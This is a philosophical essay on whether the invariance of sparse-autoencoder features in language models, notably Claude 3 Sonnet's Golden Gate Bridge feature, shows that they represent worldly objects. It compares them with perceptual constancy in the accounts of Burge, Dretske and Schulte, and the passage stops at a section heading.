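# Does invariance across languages, images and wordings show that a model's features are about things?

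## Features, distal content and perceptual constancy

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside them, called features, that respond to the same concept in different forms. A feature for a famous bridge may respond to the bridge's English and Chinese names, a description that never names it, and a photograph. Similarly, a sheet of paper looks white to us at noon and in a dim room, though far less light reaches the eye in the dim room. Tyler Burge and other philosophers of perception treat this capacity, called perceptual constancy, as a mark of states that represent objects in the world and not just the stimulation of a sense organ.

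It is unclear whether constancy is also a sign of distal content in language models, which receive only text and, in some cases, images. A feature that responds to passages about the bridge in both English and Chinese might be about the bridge, or it might be about a kind of passage that appears in many languages. In the second case, the bridge is not part of what the feature represents, even if researchers have labelled the feature that way.

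### From tokens to a feature

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which include whole words, word-parts such as "-ing" and punctuation marks (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers, where each vector picks up information from the surrounding text. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network to make that token more probable in that context. Models that accept pictures also turn patches of the image into vectors.

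Researchers learn almost nothing by reading such a vector one number at a time. As Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, because the network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. It represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activity, and these directions overlap slightly. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as a single unit of representation.

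To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few active features out of a large set, and the whole set is its dictionary. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company had released that March. They took the activity halfway through the model, one token at a time, and approximated it like this:

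$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity at that token, written as $D$ numbers, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The dictionary has $F$ features. Feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, also a vector of $D$ numbers, and a strength $a_i$ at that token, which is never negative and nearly always zero. The offset $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token. Anthropic has not disclosed $D$, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts it above 10,000.

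The strengths come from the autoencoder's first layer:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The layer multiplies the activity, entry by entry, with a learned list of weights $\mathbf{e}_i$, adds up the products and a learned constant $c_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training then minimises the average, over many tokens, of

$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + a_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

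where the upright bars stand for the length of a vector. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum in brackets penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ (5 in these experiments) sets the exchange rate between them. The penalty on strength is what keeps most features at zero. Nothing in the formula mentions bridges, or meaning. Researchers supply the labels afterwards, by looking at what switches a feature on.

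Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million that were.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in that dictionary. Essentially all of its strongest responses are to mentions of the bridge. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand of the responses fitted the label, and the strong ones fitted well. The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

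Researchers can also steer a model by setting a feature's strength by hand and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Grindrod points out that this pushes a feature well past its usual level and that steering often breaks a model. Even if we accept the result, it does not settle whether the feature is about the bridge, because the output is still text and a feature for a kind of text would have much the same effect on it.

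Treating the dictionary as the model's own list of concepts would also be a mistake. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Chalmers finds it "somewhat questionable" that Claude's judgement of the inputs settles what a feature stands for. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still describes the effectiveness of sparse autoencoders as a matter of debate.

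### From the bridge to the feature

Suppose a visitor walks across the Golden Gate Bridge. Light travels from the bridge to the visitor's eyes, and the visitor recognises the bridge and posts a description of it that evening. Software splits the post into tokens, the tokens pass through the model's layers, and the bridge feature activates halfway through. The route through a photograph is shorter, from the bridge to a camera to image patches, and doesn't depend on anyone describing the bridge in words.

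For text, the chain from bridge to token matters at two times. During training, many posts and articles about the bridge shaped the network, and without them the model would have no such feature. Later, a user who has perhaps never seen the bridge types "Golden Gate Bridge", and the feature switches on. Most of the training texts probably came from people who had only read about the bridge, so the chain can have many links.

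Some philosophers think this ancestry is enough to connect a model's words to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano. The tracks don't refer to him, but a student who repeats the one false sentence she has read about Peano does, because her use of the name goes back through other people's uses to the man. They argue that a model's training text has the same kind of history and is therefore more than bare form. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a name in this way requires an intention to use it as others do. Both papers are about the words a model outputs. It is harder to tell whether a direction in the model's internal activity inherits anything from the history of those words, because people have never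 used such a direction, for example feature 31,164,353, to talk about a bridge.

The chain supplies three candidates for what the feature represents. It might represent certain strings, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "金門大橋", as sequences of characters. It might represent a textual category, a class of passages grouped by how they relate to other text and not by any object outside text. Words such as "suspension", "San Francisco" and "strait" would tend to appear in these passages, and certain continuations would be likely to follow them. Or the feature might represent the bridge itself.

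Coelho Mollo and Millière have terms that fit the last two. Referential grounding ties a representation to a thing in the world, while relational grounding ties it to other representations, much as a dictionary explains words with other words. Grindrod observes that, in a sense, a model that learns from raw text has direct access only to information about how words are distributed, which makes the textual category the cautious reading. But the distribution of words has causes, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if such models do refer, it is because people's talk about things left relational traces in language, which training turned into stable numerical relations.

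The best way to distinguish the candidates is by what each would count as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports a common view that a state which cannot misrepresent does not represent. A brochure for a full-size replica of the bridge in another city might use the stock phrases of San Francisco tourism. A strong response to this brochure is an error if the feature's content is the bridge, but correct if its content is a textual category, since the brochure reads just like the category's other members. If the content is the English string alone, responding to Chinese text is already an error.

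The answer may well differ between features. Templeton and colleagues list the five features that respond most strongly to the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". Alongside the bridge feature, they found one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for the names of landmarks. The "Golden Gate" phrase feature seems to represent strings, or something close to them. So a single token can activate features that plausibly have quite different kinds of content.

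### The distality problem

Philosophers discussed this difficulty long before there were language models. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson introduces it with a deliberately crude theory that a mental state represents whatever reliably causes it. By this theory, a state that cows reliably cause is about cows. But cow-shaped patterns on the retina reliably cause the same state, so the theory gives no reason to say that the state is about cows rather than those patterns.

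The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a distant object and not one of the nearer causes between them. The proximal stimulus is the input that reaches a system directly, which is light on the retina for an animal and tokens or image patches for a model. Distal content is about something further back in the causal chain. More data of the ordinary kind will not solve the problem, because ordinarily every link in the chain is present whenever the object is. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise this problem against machine-learning researchers who infer what models represent from correlations. An internal state can correlate with a dog, with the light from the dog and with the image the light forms, so the correlation does not show which of them the state represents.

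Appealing to a system's function runs into the same problem, at least at first. Natural selection favoured toads whose brains respond to worms, but those brains do so by responding to patterns of light. As Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, selection therefore favoured both responses.

The distality problem is easy to confuse with what Garson calls the vertical problem. People who agree that a state in the toad's brain is about the worm in front of it can still disagree about whether the toad represents the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated that moves. That is the vertical problem, and it presupposes that the state is about an object in the world. For the bridge feature, the distality problem is whether the feature represents the bridge at all. If it does, the vertical problem is whether it represents the bridge as a bridge,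 as a landmark, or as a thing to photograph in San Francisco.

### Perceptual constancy

The T5(2) cells in a toad's midbrain become active when something small and elongated moves in the direction of its own length, as a worm does. In an example Balthazar takes from Peter Schulte, an elongated object 1 cm high casts a retinal image 2° high when it is far away and 32° high when it is very close. By trigonometry, those distances are about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. The same cells respond to both images, although one is sixteen times as high as the other, so their activity goes with a particular size of object rather than a particular size of image.

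This is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent one property of an object as the same while the proximal stimulus varies. Constancy of size is difficult because a speck 0.6 mm high at 1.7 cm casts the same 2° image as the 1 cm object at 29 cm, so the toad cannot tell them apart by image size alone. Constancy of colour is harder, because the light that reaches the eye is the product of three quantities: the light falling on the surface, the share the surface reflects, and the share the air or water in between lets through. The visual system has to recover the surface's reflectance from this product, yet a white object in dim light can send out as much light as a grey one in bright light.

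Constancy therefore requires a response to stay the same when one object produces different stimuli, and to differ when different objects produce the same stimulus. Discussions of features in language models mostly concern the first requirement, which is called invariance. A feature is invariant if it responds in the same way when the surface form (the language, script, spelling, wording or picture) changes and the concept does not. There are also examples of the second requirement, in which the same tokens produce different responses. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the function name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as addition but not when it defines it as multiplication. Another responds to the misspelling "rihgt" in computer code but not in ordinary English. Still, neither example involves anything outside text, since even what "bar" does is determined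 by the program's text.

The comparison between toad and model then runs like this:

| | Toad | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Distant object | an elongated thing 1 cm high | the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Proximal stimulus | the retinal image | tokens or image patches |
| What varies | distance, lighting | language, script, wording |
| What stays the same | activity of the T5(2) cells | strength of the bridge feature |
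| What follows | the toad goes for its prey | the model predicts the next token |

The retinal image corresponds fairly well to the tokens, since each is the only input its system gets. The comparison is weaker for what varies. An object stays the same when it moves closer and its image changes, but rephrasing a sentence often changes its content slightly. Translation preserves content better, but it also tends to preserve which words appear together. For example, a Chinese article about the Golden Gate Bridge also mentions San Francisco, the strait and suspension cables. Changing the language may therefore preserve the same patterns that define a textual category, whereas changing an object's distance does not preserve the size of its image.

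Another difference from the toad is that the model's tokens come from people who had already recognised the bridge and chosen a name for it, whereas nobody has interpreted the light that reaches the toad's eye. Some of the constancy that researchers find in the model may therefore be human constancy that it took over from the text. Photographs avoid this problem, but constancy across photographs and text fits the standard notion less well, because the usual examples stay within one sense. Garson prefers a broader notion from Fred Dretske, on which any mechanism counts if it turns many different inputs into one state, whether they arrive through one sense or several. A feature that responds to both text and pictures fits this notion better.

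Anatomists can also identify the T5(2) cells, whereas the bridge feature is a direction that one autoencoder of one size happened to learn. A larger dictionary might split it into several features.

### What makes a feature about something, and what shows that it is

"Invariance shows that the feature is about the bridge" can mean two things. The first is that invariance makes the feature about the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the task of a theory of content as completing the sentence "R has the content C because …", and on this reading the explanation is invariance. The second is that invariance is evidence that the feature is about the bridge, but something else makes it so. For millennia before anyone knew that water is H₂O, people recognised it by its look and taste, which were good evidence that something was water but did not make it water.

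The claims fail in different ways. One clear case of a state that has the right invariance and is not about a thing would refute the claim that invariance is sufficient to make a state about a thing. The evidential claim can absorb a few such cases, as any fallible sign can. What it needs is a difference in probability. Write $I$ for the invariance that researchers observe. Then $I$ favours the bridge over a textual category only to the extent that

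$$\frac{P(I \mid \text{the feature is about the bridge})}{P(I \mid \text{the feature is about a textual category})}$$

is greater than 1. Against the hypothesis that the feature represents one English string, $I$ is strong evidence, since such a feature should stay silent on Chinese text. Against the textual category it may be weak, because a category that spans languages predicts the same responses. Two recent works urge this kind of caution. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a mapping between internal states and external facts does not establish that a model represents those facts, since different models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input. Landau and Keren argue that similar structure across models is compatible with their having learned similarly useful structures, and does not by itself fix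 what any of those structures represent.

There are three positions on these questions. The first, which draws on Burge, Dretske and Schulte, is that a feature that stays the same across enough surface forms is about the thing those forms have in common, such as the bridge. The second is that an invariant feature picks out an abstract category of text, and its invariance does not make it about a bridge. The third is that invariance does not settle a feature's content, because content depends on something else, such as the feature's causal history or how the rest of the system uses it.

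## The case that invariant features are about things

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that a sensory state represents something if and only if it is the exercise of a perceptual constancy. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary. The case for features needs only sufficiency. If a constancy is enough to make a state represent whatever stays the same, and the bridge feature has one, then the feature represents the bridge.

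### From stimulus to object

Burge starts from what he calls the underdetermination problem, which the toad faces when a near speck and a distant worm cast the same image. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use the example of a square table. As you walk around it, the retinal image changes as it might if you stood still and the table changed shape, but you see one square table throughout.

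In symbols, let $C(s)$ be the set of distant causes that could have produced the stimulus $s$. It usually has many members. Perception behaves like a function $f$ that takes each stimulus to just one of them, and there is a constancy for the cause $d$ when many different stimuli lead to it:

$$f(s_1) = f(s_2) = \dots = f(s_n) = d$$

Burge calls the regularities behind $f$ "formation principles". They favour causes that are common in the perceiver's surroundings over causes that are merely possible. Tables rarely change shape when someone walks past, so the result is a steady square. Burge insists that this involves no reasoning, conscious or unconscious. The principles describe the visual system the way Kepler's laws describe the solar system, and planets can follow Kepler's laws without representing them.

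The retinal image of a table depends on both the table and the perceiver's position, but the perceived shape depends almost entirely on the table. Burge calls this separation of the object from the perceiver's position "objectification", and he thinks it is what turns a mere reaction to stimulation into a perception of something in the world.

It also makes error possible. Formation principles favour common causes, so they fail when the cause is uncommon. An Ames room is a lopsided room that looks rectangular through a peephole, so that a person in the near corner looks like a giant. Here $f(s) = d$, but the real cause is some other member of $C(s)$. A state that can be wrong in this way has conditions under which it would be right, and for Burge, having such conditions is the mark of representation. Adams and Maher contrast such states with a fossil thighbone of Megalosaurus, a dinosaur.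 The fossil's shape carries information about the bone that formed it, but it can't carry misinformation. If a palaeontologist mistakes some of the surrounding rock for bone, the error is the palaeontologist's.

Many philosophers instead explain error with teleosemantic theories, which hold that a state's content depends on what selection favoured it for doing. Error is then a kind of malfunction. Burge thinks these theories confuse being wrong with failing to perform a biological function. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often may outlive its rivals, so a detector can be wrong most of the time and still do its biological job. He accepts that perceptual states have biological functions, but he doesn't think having a function is enough for them to be right or wrong about anything.

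Adams and Maher doubt that variation in the stimulus can matter as much as Burge needs. A sphere has the same round outline from every side, so if representing a shape required a varying outline, we would represent the shapes of cubes but not of spheres, which seems wrong. Similarly, a language model's training text might contain only one spelling of an obscure village's name and one sentence about it. A feature for the village would have almost nothing to be invariant across, yet it isn't obvious that it would be any less about a place than the bridge feature is. A defender of Burge can answer that the capacity for constancy matters, not how much variation it meets. Even without that answer, the examples only count against the claim that constancy is necessary. But they raise the suspicion that something other than the variation makes both kinds of state about things.

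### Many routes to one state

Fred Dretske reached a similar idea by way of information theory. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske summarises his book of 1981, which defines the information in a signal by conditional probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

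where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A working fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, because it wouldn't give that reading otherwise.

Information in this sense passes down a chain. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. Dretske calls this the xerox principle. A passage of text could in theory carry information about a bridge this way, however many writers it has passed through, but the required probability of 1 is hard to reach because people also write falsehoods and fiction. The principle also doesn't solve the distality problem, because the signal carries information about every link in the chain, including the ringing, the button and the finger.

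Dretske's other, more useful observation is that indefinitely many sensory inputs can have the same cognitive outcome even if they have no identifiable physical property in common apart from their relations to other things. We can then state the regularity only by mentioning the information that the inputs share. Dretske's example is a program that recognises the letter A. It has to discard the size, orientation and colour of each A and produce one internal structure for all of them. If it passed on everything it received, it wouldn't be recognising anything. Similarly, a feature's strength is a single number, and if the feature is fully invariant, that number doesn't depend on whether the bridge's name was in English or Chinese.

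By 1986 Dretske had come to tie content to function, and Garson reports his argument. If a bacterium has an internal magnet and no other way to detect magnetic north, Dretske admits that nothing settles whether its state is about north or about some nearer cause. He treats an animal with two ways of detecting a rattlesnake differently. Seeing the snake is enough to produce the state $R$, and so is hearing its rattle. Dretske argues that $R$ is about the snake, the common cause, rather than the sight or the sound, since either one can produce $R$ without the other.

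In 2018 Peter Schulte turned this into a theory of perception. He built on Karen Neander's view that the content of a perceptual state is whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. In the version Balthazar sets out, a perceptual state $R$ has the content "something $D$ is present" if and only if the system has the function of producing $R$ in response to things that are $D$, because they are $D$. The system has this function because earlier systems responded in this way and selection kept them partly because they did.

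Neander uses two counterfactuals to give the clause "because they are $D$" a definite meaning. Suppose a worm crawls past a toad and the toad's T5(2) cells become active. The cells would also have responded to a strip of cardboard with the same shape and movement, but not to food with a different shape and movement. So the cells respond to the worm because it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, not because it is edible.

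Schulte then uses constancy to rule out the nearer causes. Toads caught prey at many distances, so no single retinal image was present every time the cells performed their function, but the object was. Schulte concludes that the object is the only external cause "that is always present in normal situations", meaning situations like those in which the system acquired its function.

Balthazar points out that this works only if the constancy was in use while selection was shaping the response. If a species' ancestors lived under light that never varied, a white object always sent the same light to their eyes, and selection favoured a response to the light as much as to the object. Their descendants might have a capacity for colour constancy, but because no ancestor used it, it doesn't help make their states about objects. The same condition should apply to language models, so the surface forms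 that matter are the ones that appeared in training. If researchers later find that a feature also responds to a form that was not in training, such as a rare cipher, on Schulte's theory that response doesn't help determine the feature's content.

### The long disjunction

So far the argument has ruled out any single stimulus. But why not say that $R$ is about all of them at once? The content would then be a long disjunction:

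$$S_1 \text{ or } S_2 \text{ or } S_3 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } S_n$$

The disjunction is true whenever the state normally occurs, so it passes the test as well as the object does. For the bridge feature, it would be a very long list that includes the English name, the Chinese name, "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and certain arrangements of image patches.

Dretske's answer is that some creatures keep adding to the list. Garson's illustration is a kangaroo rat that can already detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound and then learns to detect them by smell. Write $T_1$ for the set of stimuli that produce $R$ before the learning and $T_2$ for the set afterwards:

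$$T_1 = \{\text{sight}, \text{sound}\}, \qquad T_2 = \{\text{sight}, \text{sound}, \text{smell}\}$$

If the content of $R$ were the list, it would have changed when the rat learned the smell. For the content to stay the same, we have to say that $R$ is about snakes. Dretske says that an association mechanism adds to the list by making new stimuli signs of the same thing.

Dretske sometimes wrote as though $R$ had two contents, one that changes with the list and one that stays the same. Garson thinks this was a mistake and that $R$ has only the constant content. Content follows function, and no mechanism in kangaroo rats has the function of responding to the particular list that one rat has built up. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and to unchanging content fails to show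 how a state could misrepresent. This is a real difficulty. Suppose the rat learns to respond to a smell that snakes share with some harmless lizard. If whatever learning recruits counts as a proper trigger, it is hard to say why the rat is wrong when it responds to the lizard.

Schulte handles the disjunction differently, by saying that a perceptual state is about its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". A snake is one thing and the list is many, so the state is about the snake. This rule has the advantage of covering animals that never learn a new sign. Garson calls it ad hoc because it gives the right answer but nothing else in Schulte's theory requires it, whereas Dretske adds no rule and only points out a fact about certain animals.

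It also isn't clear that the rule always favours the object. The obvious candidate for what colour vision detects is a surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects. Balthazar notes that surfaces can have the same reflectance for very different physical reasons, including the energy levels of their electrons and the size and shape of their particles. Reflectance, the distant property, then begins to look like a disjunction too.

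This affects some features more than others. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, so the content "the Golden Gate Bridge" is hardly disjunctive. But Claude 3 Sonnet also has a feature for transit infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. These have little in common physically. If we prefer the least disjunctive cause, we have much less reason to say that this feature is about a kind of thing in the world rather than a kind of text about getting from one place to another.

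### One sense or several

Garson's main criticism, published in 2019, is about how much variety the argument needs. Schulte requires a constancy mechanism, whereas Dretske allows inputs to come through several senses, or through one sense that uses different signs of the same thing. Garson observes that Schulte supports his narrow requirement with the same reasoning Dretske used for the broad one. He compares this to arguing that knowledge requires justified true belief on exactly the grounds someone else gave for saying it requires true belief. Adding "justified" would need a further reason.

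Garson anticipates that Schulte could say he only meant to explain sensory perception. In that case, Garson thinks, they may disagree mainly about method, and Garson prefers the theory that covers more cases. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that the criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems, one empirical and one about changes in what a mechanism has the function of responding to.

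We want to say that a toad sees something small and elongated even if it can't learn new signs of such things, but Dretske's answer to the disjunction doesn't apply to a toad that can't learn them. And if each newly learned sign gives the rat's mechanism a new function, the content changes along with the list of signs, which Dretske was trying to avoid. The content would stay the same if, as Garson claims, the mechanism has one general function throughout, but someone would have to show that rats have such a mechanism.

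This disagreement matters a good deal for language models. The most striking fact about the bridge feature is that it responds to both text and photographs. If any many-to-one mapping is enough, this is the best evidence that features are about things, because a photograph and a Chinese sentence are about as different as two stimuli can be. If the constancy has to be within a single sense, such as vision, the responses to text and to photographs have to be assessed separately.

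A feature might show something close to ordinary perceptual constancy across the photographs if it responded equally to the bridge from the north and the south, in fog and in sunshine. But we can't assume that models that accept pictures have such constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 155 of them on constancy of colour, size and shape. The results were uneven, with a clear split between shape and the other two. A model may therefore connect a picture of the bridge with its name and still track its size or colour poorly. Text fits Schulte's theory less well, because the theory is about sensory states and reading isn't a sense. The English and Chinese names do fit Dretske's description of one channel that carries different signs of the same thing.

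I think Garson has the better of this particular point.

The argument was that no single stimulus is always present, and this is even more obvious when the stimuli come through different senses. Requiring them all to come through one sense might be a good way to separate perception from thought, but it doesn't help explain why a state is about a distant object.

### From animals to features

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, come closest to applying this reasoning to features. Training text in many languages describes the Golden Gate Bridge as San Francisco's most famous landmark, an Art Deco marvel and an orange bridge, and the training data may also include pictures of it from every angle. They argue that responding to all of these in the same way greatly helps the model predict what comes next, so training favours a single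 internal state that unites them. They take the bridge feature to be that state.

They base the label on the bridge feature's sensitivity, the specificity of its strongest responses and the effect of steering it. Sensitivity alone wouldn't be enough, since a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would respond to the same inputs. They also point out that many features, such as some related to refusing a request, spotting a joke or summarising a text, don't stand for anything outside the model's task. So the claim is only about some invariant features, and we need a reason to count the bridge feature among them.

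Beckmann and Queloz want to show that models have a kind of conceptual understanding, which is not quite the same as solving the distality problem. They write of the bridge being "present in the input context", but the input contains only a name, a description or a picture of it. Their account of training can also be used to argue against the view that features are about things. They stress that a model learns to distinguish inputs only when doing so improves its predictions. If two bridges differed in a way that never affected what anyone wrote about them, training on text would not lead the model to tell them apart.

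The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a way to connect a name with the bridge it names. Beckmann and Queloz borrow her term "same-tracking", which means recognising that different signs concern the same thing. In Millikan's theory, a "unitracker" recognises the signs and a "unicept" stores the information about that thing. A passage in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Beyond Concepts* describes a unitracker as taking in "a diversity of proximal stimulations over time" and treating them as signs of one thing. For example, we recognise a relative by face, voice, walk or handwriting, and store what we learn together.

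Millikan treats language as one more route of this kind. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* quotes her example of rain. Rain sounds different on a roof, on earth, on snow and on water, and we hear it as rain each time. It sounds different again when it reaches us through English, in the words "It's raining!" Millikan thinks that when we understand speech, we usually perceive what it is about directly, without making inferences about the words or the speaker's intentions. If she is right, a sentence about the bridge is a medium through which the reader perceives the bridge, and a model that responds to the bridge through English, Chinese and photographs is tracking it through three media.

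Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, could think about clouds. Millikan (2025) suggests in *Unicepts* that this required a unicept for collecting information about clouds, much of which must have come through language. Shea notes in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* that, on Millikan's view, what a unicept refers to doesn't depend on how well the thing fits the descriptions stored in it, so two people with very different conceptions can think about the same object. This weakens a natural argument for the textual reading, which is that a model knows only how words about the bridge go together and so can't be representing the bridge. By the same reasoning, Keller's thoughts about clouds would have been only about patterns in language. But Keller could feel rain and cold air, and she had learned her first words for things she could touch. A model that receives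 only text is a more extreme case, and Keller's example doesn't show that language alone is enough to represent things.

With these pieces, the argument for the bridge feature runs as follows:

1. The feature responds strongly to many surface forms of the bridge, including names in several languages, descriptions and photographs, and weakly or not at all to other things. (Empirical.)
2. These forms have no simple property of tokens or image patches in common. (Empirical.)
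3. The training data contained a similar variety of forms, and training produced a single response to them because this improved the model's predictions. (Empirical.)
4. If training keeps a response because of what the response achieves, the response has a function. (Philosophical.)
5. A state with such a function is about the cause that was always present when it did the work that training kept it for. A list of stimuli doesn't qualify, either because the list is open-ended or because it is less natural than a single cause. (Philosophical.)
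6. The bridge is the only cause that was always present. (Partly empirical.)
7. Therefore the feature is about the bridge.

Experiments can settle the first two premises fairly directly, but the third is harder to settle. Beckmann and Queloz give a good reason to expect training to favour a unified response, but this doesn't show that it did. This training also shaped only the model, not the autoencoder's dictionary. So if anything has a function here, it is the pattern in the model's activity, and the dictionary entry is at best a good description of that pattern.

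The fourth premise requires that something can have a function without biological evolution. Landau and Keren think this is possible, and it would be strange for a teleosemantic theory to rule it out, since the theory relies on a process that keeps what works. Dretske cared at least as much about learning in one animal's lifetime as about the evolution of its species. Burge's view is different, as we will see.

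The fifth premise is open to the same dispute about disjunctions, and Dretske's side of it raises the question of whether a model can recruit new signs after training, when its weights normally stop changing. It can do so within a single text, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the function name "bar". One could test the bridge feature in the same way, by telling a model that some sailors call the Golden Gate Bridge "the Old Harp" and checking whether the feature responds to that name for the rest of the conversation. If it does, the feature's list of triggers has no fixed end, as Dretske's reply requires. This would count against the view that the feature is about a list of strings, but much less against the view that it is about a textual category, because a category of text can gain new members too.

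The argument depends most on the remaining premise, the sixth. Whether the bridge was a cause of all those passages and pictures is an empirical question, and for most of them it presumably was. The word "only" is harder to defend, because a complex property of the text itself, a proximal surrogate, might also have been present every time. In that case the argument wouldn't show which one the feature is about. Schulte's theory also has a further condition that selects the nearer of two equally natural causes, which on the face of it would favour the text.

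### Whether Burge would accept the transfer

Burge would probably reject this argument, although it borrows his central idea, because his criterion is for perception and he has a narrow view of what perception covers. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks each perceptual system represents a small number of attributes, such as shape, brightness and colour, and works largely without help from language and belief. To represent a piano or a teacup as such, an animal needs capacities beyond perception. The same is surely true of a suspension bridge. So even in a human being, the closest counterpart to the bridge feature wouldn't be a perceptual state by Burge's standards, and his claim about sufficiency wouldn't apply to it.

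Burge is also strict within perception. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, complains that Burge denies content to most smells and tastes, to feelings of heat and pain, and to the visual states of bees in fast flight, because they lack the required constancies. Schwarz thinks Burge is stipulating this rather than discovering it, and notes that biologists do attribute content to the states of bees. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz will worry less about whether features meet Burge's standard, but will also have less reason to treat constancy as special.

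Gross illustrates a deeper obstacle in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation* with the example of salmon. A salmon on its way home swings its head from side to side, samples the water, and turns towards the side with more of the chemical traces it encountered on its way to the sea. It keeps its heading while the water around it changes, which is a constancy of a sort. Burge doesn't count it as a perceptual constancy, because he thinks we should attribute content only where the explanation needs it, and the sampling and turning explain the behaviour without saying that the salmon represents a direction. Gross concludes that "perceptual constancies are sufficient for perception" is trivially true, since a constancy counts as perceptual only if it already works on representations. The claim therefore can't settle disputed cases such as the bridge feature.

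If Gross is right, showing that a feature is invariant falls well short of Burge's standard. We would also have to show that the best explanation of the model's behaviour needs to mention the bridge, and it might not. We could instead say that certain inputs strengthen the feature, which in turn makes certain tokens more probable. That explanation is more like the one for the salmon than like the explanations in vision science.

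Burge also asks for more than constancy. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he says that perceptual content depends on causal relations to the physical environment, and that the candidates for it come from what animals already dealt with when they ate, mated and found their way around. He rules out proximal stimulation as the content of perception because it plays no great part in explaining these activities. A language model did nothing of this kind before it represented anything. Its whole training consisted of dealing with tokens and image patches, so the reasoning that favours objects as the content of an animal's perception seems to favour the stimulus as the content of a model's features.

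The same interview suggests another route to the bridge. Burge says that some of our concepts, especially those we express in language, depend on our relations to other people who connect us to the environment. Perhaps a model depends on people in a similar way, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue for the words it outputs. But then its connection to those people would make the feature about the bridge, and its invariance would be at most a sign that the connection was in order. (A separate objection, about whether a constancy mechanism could have more than borrowed content, also comes from Adams and Maher.)

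Philosophers who have taken up Burge's idea differ in what they could accept. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, combines it with teleosemantics, using functions where Burge relies on psychological explanation. A function can come from training, which makes this version easier to apply to language models, although Gross objects that Schulte's notion of perceptual constancy already presupposes representation. Schulte also confines himself to sensory states, so he could accept at most an argument about features that respond to pictures. Dretske's version has no such limit, and Garson values it for that reason. If Millikan's view of language is added to Dretske's version, the argument covers both text and pictures. Its defenders don't need Burge to agree with it, but they do need the sixth premise.

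## The case that invariant features are abstract categories of text

The argument that features are about things works only if the bridge is the only cause that was present every time the feature performed its function. Balthazar thinks the corresponding claim about vision is false. A visual system can respond to a surface only through the light that reaches it. If it responds in the same way to a white surface under many kinds of lighting, it must be responding to some property of the light, and that property will be present whenever the system gets the colour right. There is then as much reason to take that property as the content of the response as there is to take the white surface.

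### The brightest region

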